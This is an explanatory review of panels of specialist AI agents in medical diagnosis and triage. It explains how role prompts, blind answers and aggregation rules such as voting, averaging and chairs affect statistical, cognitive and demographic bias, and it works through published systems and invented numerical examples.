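# Panels of specialist AI agents: does consensus reduce bias?

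## What a panel of specialist agents is, and what bias means

A panel of specialist AI agents is a group of language-model programs that judge the same case in different professional roles, such as family doctor and cardiologist. A fixed procedure turns their separate conclusions into one answer. The design is most developed in medicine, where it imitates the case conference. Its developers often expect the agents' opinions to correct one another's biases. That expectation is hard to test because researchers use "bias" to mean several different things, and a panel may remove one but not another.

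### The parts of a panel

In an invented example, a 58-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with three weeks of breathlessness, a tight chest and one swollen calf. At the top of her record a nurse has written "anxious, recently bereaved". Four programs receive the same text, containing her history, examination, blood results and chest X-ray report. Their instructions give each a different role: primary-care doctor, cardiologist, lung specialist or radiologist. Each produces its answer without seeing the others. The primary-care program's answer is that she has panic attacks and can wait. The cardiology program returns suspected heart failure, and the other two return a suspected blood clot in the lung, which would need treatment at once.

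Each of these programs is an agent: a language model with instructions, a place in a workflow and sometimes tools or a memory. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) use a stricter definition in *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare*. They count a system as agentic only if it works in several steps that build on one another, calls outside tools or databases, keeps a memory between steps, or divides responsibilities among several roles. A model that reads one question and gives one reply does not qualify, so the cardiology program would not count by itself. The four programs together qualify because they divide the work.

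A role prompt, or persona, is the text that makes a program answer as a cardiologist, for example. It can prescribe a manner as well as a profession. Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Consistent but Biased*, simulated a spine-surgery department of seven agents and rewrote only the opening instructions of the department head and the deputy to make the head consultative, autocratic or avoidant. A role prompt adds no training or patient data. Unless the developer chooses otherwise, the "cardiologist" and the "radiologist" are the same model given different instructions.

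The four agents form a panel, called a single-model panel if they all run on one model and a mixed panel if they run on different models. The aggregation rule combines their four answers into one. In a simple vote, the panel's answer is a clot, which gets two votes, while heart failure and panic get one each. With averaging, each agent states a probability that the patient has a clot, say 10, 30, 60 and 60 per cent, and the panel reports the mean, 40 per cent. A panel can also use a chair, an agent that reads the others' answers and writes the final decision, as the head does in the simulated spine department. A chair can side with the primary-care agent against the other three. The choice of rule can therefore determine whether the woman is sent for a scan or back to the waiting room, even when the four opinions are the same.

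Designs also differ in their communication structure, meaning who reads whose answer before the decision. In the example nobody reads anybody's until the end.

### Three meanings of bias

Bias, in the statistical sense, is error that leans in one direction across many cases. Measuring it requires a set of cases, a reference answer for each, and the sign and size of every error. Emergency triage, the ranking of patients by urgency, is well suited to this because it has a standard five-level scale, the Emergency Severity Index, on which level 1 is the most urgent. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* compared two language models and a group of nurses with a physician's rating. It reported the average size of the errors separately from the share of patients whom each rated too urgent (over-triage) or not urgent enough (under-triage). Both measures are needed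 because errors of the same average size can contain different amounts of bias. If a model rates half its patients one level too high and the other half one level too low, its average error is one level, but it has no overall bias because the errors cancel out. The average error would also be one level if the model rated every patient one level too low, but then all of the error would be bias.

This kind of measure depends on the reference answer, and sometimes there is none that everyone accepts. Bai and colleagues regarded the published treatment of their surgical cases as one team's choice, so they defined bias as a shift away from the rulings of a chair with no persona. Such a shift shows that a prompt pushed decisions to one side, but not whether it pushed them towards the right treatment.

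A cognitive bias is a habit of reasoning, not a pattern in the errors. *Clarifying the muddle*, a taxonomy of such biases in medicine, describes them as processes that depart systematically from the norms of logic and statistics and impair judgement. Panel designers perhaps most often mention anchoring, in which an early piece of information has too much influence on everything that follows. An agent that anchors would give too much weight to the nurse's word "anxious" and too little to a swollen calf. Martínez and Martínez (2026), in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, separate this from confirmation bias, the selective search for later evidence that supports a favoured diagnosis. The two can look identical, because in both cases the doctor keeps the first diagnosis despite contrary findings. To tell them apart, they propose an experiment in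 which some doctors form their hypotheses before receiving a cue and others form them afterwards. Some cues would suggest a disease, and others would be medically meaningless, such as "you are the 47th patient today".

Tests for cognitive bias in language models similarly compare answers to the same question with and without a trigger. *CogBias* (2026), a benchmark, includes questions about how common a disease is. The model first reads an irrelevant high figure ("Is it more or less than 80%?") and then gives its own estimate. The benchmark compares this with the model's estimate after a low figure. It also turns off randomness in the model's replies, so that chance does not produce the difference. One could test the invented panel the same way, by deleting the nurse's note and running the case again.

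Premature closure, the other habit that recurs in this literature, means settling on a diagnosis before there is enough information to support it. It has no single agreed measure:

- Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, gave medical students 12 written cases, each with a distracting detail at the start, at the end or nowhere. In one, a man with liver cirrhosis had an operation for prostate cancer years ago, and "recurrent prostate cancer" is the error that the detail invites. They counted such errors and timed the reading in seconds per word, on the reasoning that someone who has already decided will hurry through the rest.
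- Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, removed the correct option from multiple-choice medical questions, told the models that they could abstain, and counted how often they chose an answer anyway.
- Ke, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Clinical Decision-Making Through Multi-Agent Conversations*, collected cases in which a cognitive bias had misled the real doctors, and compared a panel's first diagnosis with its diagnosis after discussion.

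These procedures measure different things: hurried reading, failure to abstain, and the repair of a wrong answer. Only the last directly concerns a panel, and it is the least specific, because a correct diagnosis after discussion could equally mean that the discussion undid a bias or that a second attempt at a hard case helps. Researchers also disagree about whether premature closure is a cognitive bias. Al Essa and colleagues say it is not, and regard it as the consequence of misplaced confidence in an early hypothesis.

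A demographic disparity is a difference in decisions caused by a person's race, sex or age when everything else is the same. The usual way to measure it is the counterfactual swap, which runs the same case several times and changes only the demographic label. *Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) used records of real emergency patients in versions that were identical except for the label, including one version with no label. For comparisons by sex, it used only cases it classed as sex-invariant, since a patient's sex can properly change the care they need. It then recorded how often the swap changed the triage level, and in which direction. Direction is more informative than frequency because an agent whose answers vary from run to run will sometimes change the triage level by chance. Chance should move patients up about as often as down, whereas a disparity would move them in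 one direction more often than the other.

### Why accuracy can rise while a disparity stays

Suppose an agent triages 100 patients twice, once with each patient described as Black and once as White, and every mistake is off by one triage level. A panel then does the same. The numbers are invented.

| | Correct | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, Black label | 70 | 20 | 10 |
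| One agent, White label | 70 | 10 | 20 |
| Panel, Black label | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| Panel, White label | 80 | 5 | 15 |

The panel rates ten more patients in a hundred correctly than the single agent does, and it is equally accurate for both labels. But its average rating is still a fifth of a level more urgent under the Black label than under the White label, the same gap as with one agent. An evaluator who checked only accuracy, even by group, would report an improvement and no unfairness.

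Wang and colleagues state that a disparity is a difference in how two versions of a patient are treated, so no measure computed on one version can reveal it, including accuracy, agreement among the agents and their confidence. The agents in a panel normally all see the same single version. A panel could also treat both versions identically and be wrong about both. *SDoH-Aware Narrative Anchoring Bias in Medical LLMs for Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support* (2026) therefore uses two scores when it runs a case with different patient backgrounds, one for correct answers and one for answers that stay the same.

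### Bias, noise and what averaging removes

Bias is error that leans in one direction, while noise is scatter among judgements of the same case that ought to agree. The book *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, made the distinction widely known. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes, 2024) illustrates it with doctors who outline a tumour on a scan. The error is bias if three doctors all draw the outline too small in the same place, and noise if their outlines fall on different sides of the true edge. Mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared.

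Language models are also noisy, because their replies normally contain a random element. Bai and colleagues measured this by running each case three times and counting the cases in which the rulings differed. However, agreement between runs can make a chair look reliable when it merely favours one ruling. If a chair gives one ruling 90 per cent of the time regardless of the patient, all three runs will match in 73 per cent of cases by chance alone (0.9³ + 0.1³).

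What a panel can do about each kind of error follows from a short calculation. Let the four agents rate the woman's urgency from 0 to 100, and let the right rating be 70. Write each agent's error as b + e, where b is the lean that all the agents share and e is the agent's own deviation, which is zero on average and has a standard deviation of s. The average of n ratings then has the error b plus the average of the e's. If the deviations are independent, highs and lows partly cancel, and the variance of their average is s²/n. The shared lean is the same in every rating, so nothing cancels it. Squaring and taking the expectation gives

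**expected squared error = b² + s²/n**

Suppose the agents lean 2 points towards too little urgency, so their ratings centre on 68, with a scatter of s = 3. One rating has an expected squared error of 4 + 9 = 13. Averaging four ratings reduces this to 4 + 2.25 = 6.25, averaging nine reduces it to 4 + 1 = 5, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 4.09. Adding more agents can't bring it below 4, because that part is the square of the lean.

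The formula also explains the triage table. If the agents lean by 2 points for one version of the patient and not at all for the other, going from one agent to nine cuts the expected squared error from 13 to 5 in the first version and from 9 to 1 in the second. The expected gap between the versions stays at 2 points because it does not depend on the number of agents.

Independence is a strong assumption. The fuller equation adds a term for errors that rise and fall together, and that term does not shrink to zero as the panel grows. *A Bias-Variance-Covariance Decomposition of Kernel Scores for Generative Models* (Gruber and Buettner, 2023) traces this equation to Ueda and Nakano (1996).

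A vote between named diagnoses has no average, but it behaves in a comparable way, strengthening whichever answer the members already favour. Suppose there are two candidate diagnoses and three independent agents. If each agent picks the right one with probability 0.7, the majority is right 78 per cent of the time. If the case is misleading and each agent is right with probability 0.4, the majority is right 35 per cent of the time, which is worse than any single member.

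Whether a lean belongs to b or to s depends on who else is on the panel. Wahid and colleagues make this point about psychological biases, which add to statistical bias when people share them and to noise when they differ from person to person. If the nurse's note draws all four agents towards anxiety, the anchoring is part of b and survives the average. If the cardiology agent fixes on the heart and the radiology agent on a faint shadow in the X-ray report, they are anchored in different directions, and averaging helps. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) applies the same idea in a model where each judge's lean has a part common to all judges, a part shared with others on the same panel, and a part of the judge's own, which is the only part that averages away.

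Different beliefs about those parts lead to three views of specialist panels. The first, which Ke and colleagues tested, is that consensus reduces bias because agents with different roles challenge and correct a mistaken first impression. The second, which Wang and colleagues defend for demographic disparities, is that consensus keeps or even amplifies any bias the agents share. The third is that the number of agents and the names of their roles matter less than how much the agents differ in their errors, which is the reason for building panels from different models.

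## How roles are assigned and answers combined

Agents on a panel may make the same error or different ones, depending partly on how each agent gets its role, what it reads before answering, and who or what decides the final answer. Four medical systems from 2024 and 2025 differ on these points, and newer panels reuse many of their methods.

An agent's first answer is blind if the agent produces it without reading another agent's answer. Blindness stops one agent's mistake from spreading to the next, but it does not make their errors statistically independent. Two agents that run on the same model and read the same misleading note can still make the same mistake.

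### Specialists made from disease profiles

The simplest of the four systems is AMSC (Agent-derived Multi-Specialist Consultation), which Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) described in *Beyond Direct Diagnosis*. It turns a patient's symptoms into a multiple-choice question whose options are the possible diseases. A language model, the 13-billion-parameter Baichuan2-chat, gives each option letter a probability of coming next, and the system rescales these probabilities to add up to one. To make a specialist, the developers add one disease's name and typical symptoms to the prompt. The test set MuZhi-4, which comes from a Chinese online consultation service, covers four childhood diseases, so there are four specialists. Each specialist gives probabilities for all four diseases, producing sixteen numbers per patient.

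Each specialist answers once, without seeing the others' output, but all of them are the same model reading the same symptoms with only the profile changed. Each specialist had higher recall for its own disease than the other specialists or the plain model did, which Wang, Zhao and colleagues take as a sign of expertise. However, recall counts only patients who have the disease, so an agent that names its own disease too readily would also score well. If this partly explains the result, each of the four specialists favors its own disease, and combining their answers can cancel some of the error.

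A small attention layer makes the final decision. It calculates weights from the table of probabilities itself, so the influence of each specialist can vary from patient to patient:

**final probabilities = Linear(softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V)**

Q, K and V are three linear transformations of the table, and d is a scaling constant. For MuZhi-4, the layer has 832 trainable parameters, and training it takes about nine seconds because the language model stays unchanged. But training requires cases with known diagnoses, and Wang, Zhao and colleagues used 568.

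On the 142 test cases, the plain model had an accuracy of 0.632, the best single specialist 0.676 and the fused panel 0.773. The panel was right about roughly 14 more patients than the best specialist. The order was the same on a ten-disease set, with accuracies of 0.427, 0.506 and 0.652. In both comparisons, only the fused panel had learned from labelled cases, so consensus is not the only difference between it and the single agents.

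In a further test of how much this matters, Wang, Zhao and colleagues gave the specialists the wrong knowledge by swapping the four diseases' profiles or using profiles of diseases that were not among the options.

| Profiles given to the specialists | Single specialist | Fused panel |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.676 | 0.773 |
| Swapped among the four diseases | 0.641 | 0.718 |
| Diseases outside the options | 0.585 | 0.702 |

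Correct knowledge helps, since the fused panel loses 5.5 points when the profiles are swapped and 7.1 when they are irrelevant. Yet a panel of specialists in irrelevant diseases still beats both the plain model and the best correctly informed specialist. Medical knowledge can't explain that. The most likely explanation is that the layer combining the answers is trained on known diagnoses. Cough, for example, occurs in 95.8 per cent of the bronchitis cases and 53.1 per cent of the upper respiratory infections. If the model diagnoses bronchitis too often because of coughs, the layer can learn to discount that answer. Averaging could not correct the error, because every specialist would have the same bias.

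AMSC may therefore remove some shared bias, but it relies on reference answers, which an untrained panel lacks. The two trained methods in the study, the attention layer and a simpler linear classifier, both outperformed majority voting and averaging. Training the attention layer on the plain model's probabilities alone would show how much the specialists add, but the published comparisons do not include that test.

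### Doctors who speak in turn

Multi-Agent Conversation (MAC) combines agents' opinions through discussion and needs no training. *Enhancing diagnostic capability with multi-agents conversational large language models* (2025) introduced the method, tested it on 302 cases of rare disease, and reported more accurate diagnoses than GPT-4 gave alone. The best arrangement had four doctor agents and a supervisor, all running on GPT-4. According to *A Review of Multi-Agent AI Systems for Biological and Clinical Data Analysis*, each doctor agent had its own area of knowledge or style of reasoning.

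In *Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the system with three doctor agents. The supervisor opens the discussion, and the doctors then speak in a fixed order. On each turn, a doctor reads the conversation so far and the supervisor's latest feedback, then submits a ranked list of ten diagnoses with short reasons. The discussion stops when the supervisor judges that the list has settled, or after 13 turns. The panel's answer is the list in the supervisor's closing message.

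In this arrangement, only the first doctor agent to speak answers without seeing another agent's opinion. Suppose the primary-care agent speaks first about the breathless woman from the earlier example and puts panic attacks at the top of its list. The cardiology agent reads that list before forming its own view, so the protocol exposes it to the kind of early information that causes anchoring. The supervisor steers the discussion, decides when it is over and writes the result without counting votes.

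Roles are optional in this design. The original MAC gave its doctors specialised prompts, but Yuan and colleagues gave all of theirs the same general instructions so that any difference in results would come from the models, not the roles. *A Multidisciplinary Team–Based Large Language Model Framework for Predicting Postoperative Neurological Complications* describes a more recent system of the same type, which gives each role part of the case. The patients have had surgery for a tear in the aorta. The surgeon agent considers the operation and the anatomy, the anaesthesiologist agent considers how blood flow was managed during surgery, and the neurologist agent considers the state of the brain and its vessels.

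### Recruiting a team to fit the case

AMSC and MAC use the same panel for every patient. MDAgents, by Kim, Park and colleagues (2024), first determines whether a panel is necessary. A moderator agent, acting as a general practitioner, rates the complexity of the case as low, moderate or high. A recruiter agent then chooses the specialists and uses a notation to specify which are on the same level and which rank below others.

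A low-complexity case goes to one primary-care agent, whose reply becomes the final answer. A moderate case goes to a team that discusses it over several rounds. In each round, the agents read their colleagues' opinions and choose which of them, if any, to talk to. They are prompted to give their opinion "in a way to convince other expert". If they still disagree, the moderator reads the discussion and writes feedback for each of them. A high-complexity case passes through a series of teams, beginning with an initial assessment team and ending with a review team. Each team's lead clinician produces a report that later teams build on.

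The agents' opinions are not independent by the end of this process, because in a moderate case the agents have read each other's opinions and tried to persuade each other, and in a high-complexity case the later teams start from earlier conclusions. A separate decision-maker agent then reads the conversation or the reports and gives the answer. Its prompt can tell it to use majority voting, but this is only an instruction to a language model, and no program counts the votes.

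Whether agents work in sequence or in parallel can affect accuracy a good deal. On difficult questions that combine images and text, Kim and colleagues found that agents working without discussion were 39 per cent accurate in sequence and 56 per cent accurate in parallel. With discussion, the figures were 45 and 59 per cent. This is consistent with errors in early answers carrying over into later ones, but the experiment did not examine individual errors to confirm it.

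The complexity rating is also a risk, because one agent makes it before any specialist has seen the case. If the moderator gives too much weight to the nurse's word "anxious" and rates the breathless woman's case as simple, a single primary-care agent will answer and there will be no consensus to correct the mistake. Kim and colleagues checked the ratings with 25 exam questions, solving each one ten times at every level of complexity. The moderator chose the most successful level with an average probability of 0.81, but the standard deviation was 0.29, so it did much worse on some questions. Sending every case to a larger panel did not improve accuracy on text-only questions. The adaptive system reached 81.2 per cent, compared with 71.6 per cent when every case went to a discussion team and 65.8 per cent when every case went through the full series of teams.

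A panel can also recruit specialists during the discussion. In *Challenge-Aware Knowledge Recruitment with Meta-Agent Supervision for Medical Multi-Agent Reasoning* (November 2026), Riccio, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò test who should request them, starting with two specialists and allowing up to five. They first asked the agents themselves whether the panel lacked any expertise. On 894 hard medical questions, agents running on GPT-4.1-mini requested a colleague only three times, although 75.3 per cent of their answers were wrong. Agents running on the weaker GPT-4o-mini made 219 requests.

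The researchers therefore added a "Challenger", an agent outside the panel that reads the reasoning and names a specific gap in it without supplying the answer. The panel then decides whether filling that gap needs another specialty. On 100 exam questions with GPT-4.1-mini, accuracy was 54 per cent with this method, 46 per cent with the Challenger but no recruitment, and 43 per cent when the panel recruited on its own initiative. On the main set of 862 questions with GPT-4o-mini, the additional specialist raised accuracy by only 0.8 points. Still, the three requests in 894 questions are a reason to doubt any design that relies on a panel to notice what it is missing.

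### Blind first answers and a shared summary

Of the four older systems, MDTeamGPT (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) separates independent judgement from discussion most clearly. A primary-care agent must select a team from a list of eight specialists and explain its choice. The radiologist, pathologist and pharmacist take part in every case. The quality of the selection can vary. In one of the paper's examples, the agent assigns an obstetrician but no paediatrician or neurologist to a one-year-old boy with drooping eyelids and increasing weakness, though the example may be meant only to illustrate the output format.

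The consultation then proceeds as follows:

1. Each specialist reads the case and chooses an answer without seeing what the others have written.
2. A lead physician sorts the statements under four headings: points on which the agents agree, points on which they conflict, independent points that only one of them raised, and an integrated summary of everything.
3. In the second round the specialists read this sorted version and answer again. From the third round onwards they read the sorted versions of the previous two rounds, and nothing older.
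4. The discussion ends when all of them choose the same answer. If they have not agreed after ten rounds, the majority decides, and the system breaks a tie at random.
5. A safety and ethics reviewer checks the outcome and settles the final wording and conclusion.

Specialists in MDTeamGPT give their first answers without seeing each other's. To keep these answers independent, the developers also withhold the system's library of past cases until the first round is over. Later answers depend heavily on the lead physician, even though it does not vote, because the specialists learn their colleagues' views only through its summary. The summary has a heading for independent points, which should keep a lone objection visible if the lead physician recognises it and records it accurately.

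Chen and colleagues tested the parts separately on two sets of medical questions, using GPT-4 Turbo throughout. A single agent averaged 76.4 per cent, and an unstructured group discussion 76.3 per cent. Adding only the lead physician gave 76.8 per cent, and adding only the limit on what agents remember gave 75.9 per cent. Adding both gave 81.0 per cent, and a library built from 600 earlier consultations raised this to 87.0 per cent. Like the gain from AMSC's trained layer, this last gain comes from known answers. The system compares its conclusion in each past case with the known answer and files the case as correct or incorrect.

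*AI Consilium*, a benchmark that Bokov, Panin and colleagues published in October 2026, goes further in preserving first opinions. The system chooses one to five roles for a case, and each role writes a full opinion without seeing the others. These opinions stay fixed. A moderator combines them in a shared report, and every role votes yes or no on it. A no vote must include a criticism and a proposed change. From the second round, the roles also see the previous round's reviews. The process stops when all roles vote yes, when the moderator finds no reason for a substantive change, when a revision repeats an earlier report, or after five rounds.

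The moderator can therefore end the discussion while a specialist still objects. A final agent then receives the original opinions, the last report and all the reviews, and is instructed to state any remaining disagreement. This lets readers compare what each agent concluded alone with what the panel concluded together, which MAC's turn-by-turn conversation does not allow. In the main evaluation, Bokov and colleagues used one model at a time for everything from choosing roles to writing the final report, so although the agents form their first opinions without seeing each other's, those opinions all come from the same model.

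### Different evidence for different roles

A role can also determine what an agent reads. In *D2MDT* (2026), each specialist searches for medical evidence from the perspective of its own department, and a leader agent combines their opinions in a first report. Even if two agents run on the same model, they may make different mistakes because they have read different material.

*PHO-Agents*, a system for predicting outcomes such as death in hospital, uses two doctor agents. Shi, Shugg and colleagues (2026) give one of them research abstracts and the other clinical guidelines. The two assess the patient separately, and then a leader circulates a joint report for up to three rounds. But both also receive a summary that includes the same risk score from a conventional prediction model. In the published example, a cancer patient's initial score was 0.862 and her final score was 0.878. The example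 does not prove anchoring, since the initial score may have been right and the final calculation includes it by design, but it shows how panel members can share a starting point even when they make their first assessments separately.

Adding specialists to a panel can lower its accuracy when they all share the same evidence. Riccio and colleagues added specialists to a panel that already had a brief of retrieved evidence, and gave them the same brief. With GPT-4o-mini, accuracy fell from 26.3 to 23.0 per cent. They suggest that the brief and the new specialists addressed the same weakness, which can make them redundant or lead them into the same errors.

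### The rules for combining answers

The systems use a few aggregation rules, often more than one in the same design. In the formulas below, n is the number of agents, pᵢ(d) is the probability that agent i gives diagnosis d, and vᵢ is agent i's preferred diagnosis. The expression [vᵢ = d] equals 1 if agent i prefers d and 0 otherwise.

A majority vote chooses the diagnosis with the highest count:

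**votes(d) = Σᵢ [vᵢ = d]**

A majority means more than half, but in practice the answer with the most votes usually wins, as in the earlier example, where the blood clot won with two votes out of four. Votes are not weighted by each agent's confidence. MDTeamGPT uses this rule when discussion fails, and Riccio and colleagues' moderator uses it after three rounds.

A weighted vote gives some agents more influence than others:

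**weighted votes(d) = Σᵢ wᵢ [vᵢ = d]**

The weights wᵢ can come from an agent's stated confidence, its past accuracy or its relevance to the case. *MedCollab* (2026) has a general-practitioner agent score 23 specialists for relevance, recruit the top five and later adjust their weights. Whoever sets the weights can pass a bias on to the result. If the general-practitioner agent classifies the breathless woman's case as psychiatric, it may give the lung specialist little weight or not recruit it at all.

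The third rule averages the probabilities and chooses the diagnosis with the highest mean:

**P(d) = (1/n) Σᵢ pᵢ(d)**

Unlike a vote, this takes account of second choices and strength of opinion, and it can include weights. AMSC's attention layer is similar but more flexible. PHO-Agents finishes with a logistic regression that combines the leader's estimate with the conventional model's score, using weights learned from patients whose outcomes were known.

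Han, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Medical Decision Consensus Matrix System*, add up weighted preferences for seven cancer treatments, and their weights have a curious property. An agent's score for each treatment is multiplied by

**confidence / (1 + ln(1 + number of concerns))**

where the concerns are clinical worries, such as a risk to the heart, that the agent has put on record. An agent with three concerns has only 42 per cent of the influence of an equally confident agent with none. The formula is meant to reduce the effect of uncertain opinions, but it also penalises an agent for being thorough. The same system builds roles into its arithmetic: the oncologist agent's preferences depend mostly on a treatment's efficacy, and the radiologist agent's mostly on support from the images.

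Discussion until agreement repeats the judgement. If vᵢ(t) is agent i's answer in round t, then

**vᵢ(t + 1) = fᵢ(case, what agent i reads from round t)**

until all the answers match or the system reaches a limit. Here f stands for another run of the language model, so nothing guarantees that the answers will converge or that they will converge on the best one. The rule also needs a definition of agreement and a fallback. MDTeamGPT requires identical answers. Han and colleagues use Kendall's W, a measure of how similarly the agents rank the treatments, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. If W is 0.7 or lower, the agents furthest from the group's average receive a request to reconsider. The measure contains no information about correctness, and seven agents that made the same mistake would score 1.

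A chair's ruling has the form

**answer = g(case, v₁, …, vₙ, reasons)**

The function g is again a language model, and it may return a diagnosis that none of the other agents preferred. Some developers give it this freedom deliberately. In *MedCoRAG* (2026), a system for liver disease, a generalist agent makes the final judgement from the full discussion instead of taking the diagnosis with the highest score. *MeDxAgent* (2026) instructs its chair not to use simple majority voting and to give one relevant specialist more weight than five irrelevant ones. It also tells the chair to treat the general physician's opinion as an "unbiased baseline", although a general-physician prompt does not make a model unbiased.

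### How the rule can decide the outcome

In an invented example, five agents consider three diagnoses. Three agents slightly prefer diagnosis A to B, and the other two strongly prefer B. In the line for weighted votes, each agent's vote is weighted by the probability it gives its preferred diagnosis. The Borda count, another common voting rule, gives two points for an agent's first choice, one for its second and none for its third, and splits the points when two diagnoses tie.

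| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents 1, 2 and 3, each | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Agents 4 and 5, each | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Majority vote | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Average probability | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.05 |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 1.50 | 1.80 | 0 |
| Borda count | 7 | 7 | 1 |

Diagnosis A wins the majority vote by 3 to 2. Diagnosis B wins under averaging, by 0.63 to 0.32, and also wins the weighted vote. The Borda count is a tie. Discussion could go either way, depending on whether the two confident agents give in to the majority or persuade its three nearly undecided members. A chair could give a reasonable explanation for choosing either diagnosis.

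None of these results is correct in general. If the probabilities are trustworthy, the average is better because it uses information that the vote discards. If agents 4 and 5 are confident only because they both relied on the same misleading detail, their error determines the panel's answer under averaging, which the vote would have prevented. The choice of rule therefore depends on an assumption about whether the agents' confidence is reliable, which developers can test only on cases with known answers.

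Accuracy on real questions also varies with the voting rule. Kim and colleagues compared three rules as baselines for MDAgents. On licensing-exam questions, a majority vote was right 80.6 per cent of the time, a weighted vote 78.8 per cent and a Borda count 70.3 per cent. On questions about medical videos, the weighted vote was right 57.8 per cent of the time, the Borda count 54.5 per cent and the majority vote 50.8 per cent. Each test used only 50 questions, and results varied between runs, with standard deviations of up to 8.5 points in these comparisons, so the figures do not establish a ranking of the rules.

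The rule for combining answers also affects whether a test for demographic disparity detects anything. Suppose that changing the patient's race in the record moves agent 1 from 0.50 for A and 0.45 for B to the reverse. The vote switches from A to B, while the average for B rises only from 0.63 to 0.64. Now suppose the change instead moves agents 1, 2 and 3 to 0.48 for A and 0.47 for B. The vote stays at 3 to 2 for A, although the total shift in the agents' probabilities is larger than in the first case. A counterfactual swap test that records only the panel's voted diagnosis would therefore find a disparity in the first case but not the second.

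## The case that specialist consensus reduces bias

Developers who expect a panel to reduce bias have a good hospital team in mind. One doctor notices the swollen calf that another missed, a colleague who did not make the first diagnosis finds it easier to doubt, and one member's fondness for a particular disease has little effect if nobody else shares it. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) introduced MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system in which one language model plays five doctors. They wanted the benefits of team reasoning "while mitigating individual cognitive biases". One of the five, Dr. Challenger, looks for signs of anchoring, points out evidence against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could disprove it.

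Only experiments can show whether agents on a panel notice more and doubt the first answer, because both depend on what the agents write to one another. Their individual quirks can cancel out without any discussion between them, and there is a theorem about this.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet published the theorem in 1785. It concerns an odd number of voters, n, who choose between two answers, one of them correct. Each voter is right with the same probability p, and whether one voter is right has no bearing on whether another is. The probability that the majority is right is then

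**P = Σₖ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n**

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. If p is above one half, a majority of three or more voters is right more often than any single voter, and P approaches 1 as the group grows. If p is below one half, the majority does worse than a single voter, and P approaches 0.

If five independent voters are each right 70 per cent of the time, exactly three of them are right in 30.9 per cent of cases, exactly four in 36.0 per cent and all five in 16.8 per cent, so the majority is right in 83.7 per cent. If the question is misleading and each voter is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right in 31.7 per cent of cases.

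| Number of voters | Each right 70% of the time | Each right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 31.7% |
| 25 | 98.3% | 15.4% |

Real test sets contain both kinds of question. Suppose each voter has a 70% chance of answering correctly on 80 ordinary questions and a 40% chance on 20 misleading ones. A single voter gets 64 right on average, and a panel of five gets about 73. An evaluator would report a clear improvement, although the panel does worse than the single voter on the misleading questions. Those questions account for a third of the single voter's errors and about half of the panel's.

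With more than two possible diagnoses, the correct one still tends to get the most votes when each voter is right only 40 per cent of the time, provided the wrong votes are spread over several diseases. A misleading detail makes this less likely because it concentrates the wrong votes on one disease. The theorem also assumes that votes are independent, which is doubtful for agents that share a model.

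Since voting cannot rescue a panel on misleading cases, discussion has to change the agents' minds.

### Cases that had misled real doctors

Ke and colleagues tested this on cases in which doctors had first made a wrong diagnosis. They searched PubMed, an index of medical papers, for case reports that mention cognitive bias, and found 162. Of these, 37 had enough detail for a diagnosis, an initial error attributed to cognitive bias, and a clear final diagnosis that was not a rare disease. They used 15 of the 37 and added an unpublished case from a critical-care doctor's experience. In one of the published cases, doctors had diagnosed heart failure in an older woman with a cough and breathlessness on exertion. She actually had widespread tuberculosis, and the clue was that she was taking infliximab for rheumatoid arthritis. The agents received only the information available before the wrong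 diagnosis, with written descriptions in place of images.

All the agents ran on GPT-4 Turbo. In every team, one "junior resident" gave the first diagnosis and, after the discussion, the final one. Its prompt described it as quick to make assumptions but open to feedback. A second junior resident acted as devil's advocate, criticising the first diagnosis, pointing out what did not fit and arguing for alternatives. A recorder summarised the discussion.

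The smallest team had only these three agents. A second design added an expert in the specialty the case required, with no instruction to discuss cognitive biases. The third replaced that expert with a senior doctor, which had to identify biases in the first diagnosis and stop the juniors from settling too early. Ke and colleagues also tried larger teams, but the fifth agent did not contribute usefully to the conversation however they worded its prompt.

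Each team worked through each of the 16 cases five times, for 80 attempts per design. Three doctors with at least five years' experience read the same cases, and each gave a leading diagnosis and two alternatives.

| | First diagnosis correct | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Two residents and recorder | 0 of 80 | 51 of 80 (64%) |
| The same, with a specialist | 0 of 80 | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| The same, with a senior doctor who looks for biases | 0 of 80 | 61 of 80 (76%) |
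| Three human doctors | 13 of 48 (27%) | 23 of 48 (48%) |

The AI teams with the senior doctor and with the specialist both did significantly better than the human doctors (P = 0.002 and P = 0.03, respectively). In one case, a young woman had sharp chest pain and an X-ray recorded as showing nothing acute. The first resident diagnosed a clot in the lung, but after discussion the team with the senior doctor questioned the X-ray report and correctly diagnosed a collapsed lung in all five runs. Advocates of panels hope for this kind of questioning.

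The table gives less support to specialists. Adding one to the team of residents produced only four more correct answers in 80 attempts, while adding an agent that looks for biases produced ten more. Neither difference is reliable, because the 80 attempts are repeats of 16 cases.

The scoring also makes the gain look larger than it was. The first answer was a single diagnosis, but the final answer counted as correct if either of its two diagnoses was right. In a case of thiamine deficiency, for example, the resident ranked the right diagnosis first in three runs and second in the other two. The doctors' score rose from 27 to 48 per cent without any discussion, apparently because their final score included their alternative diagnoses. Some of the panels' improvement probably has the same cause.

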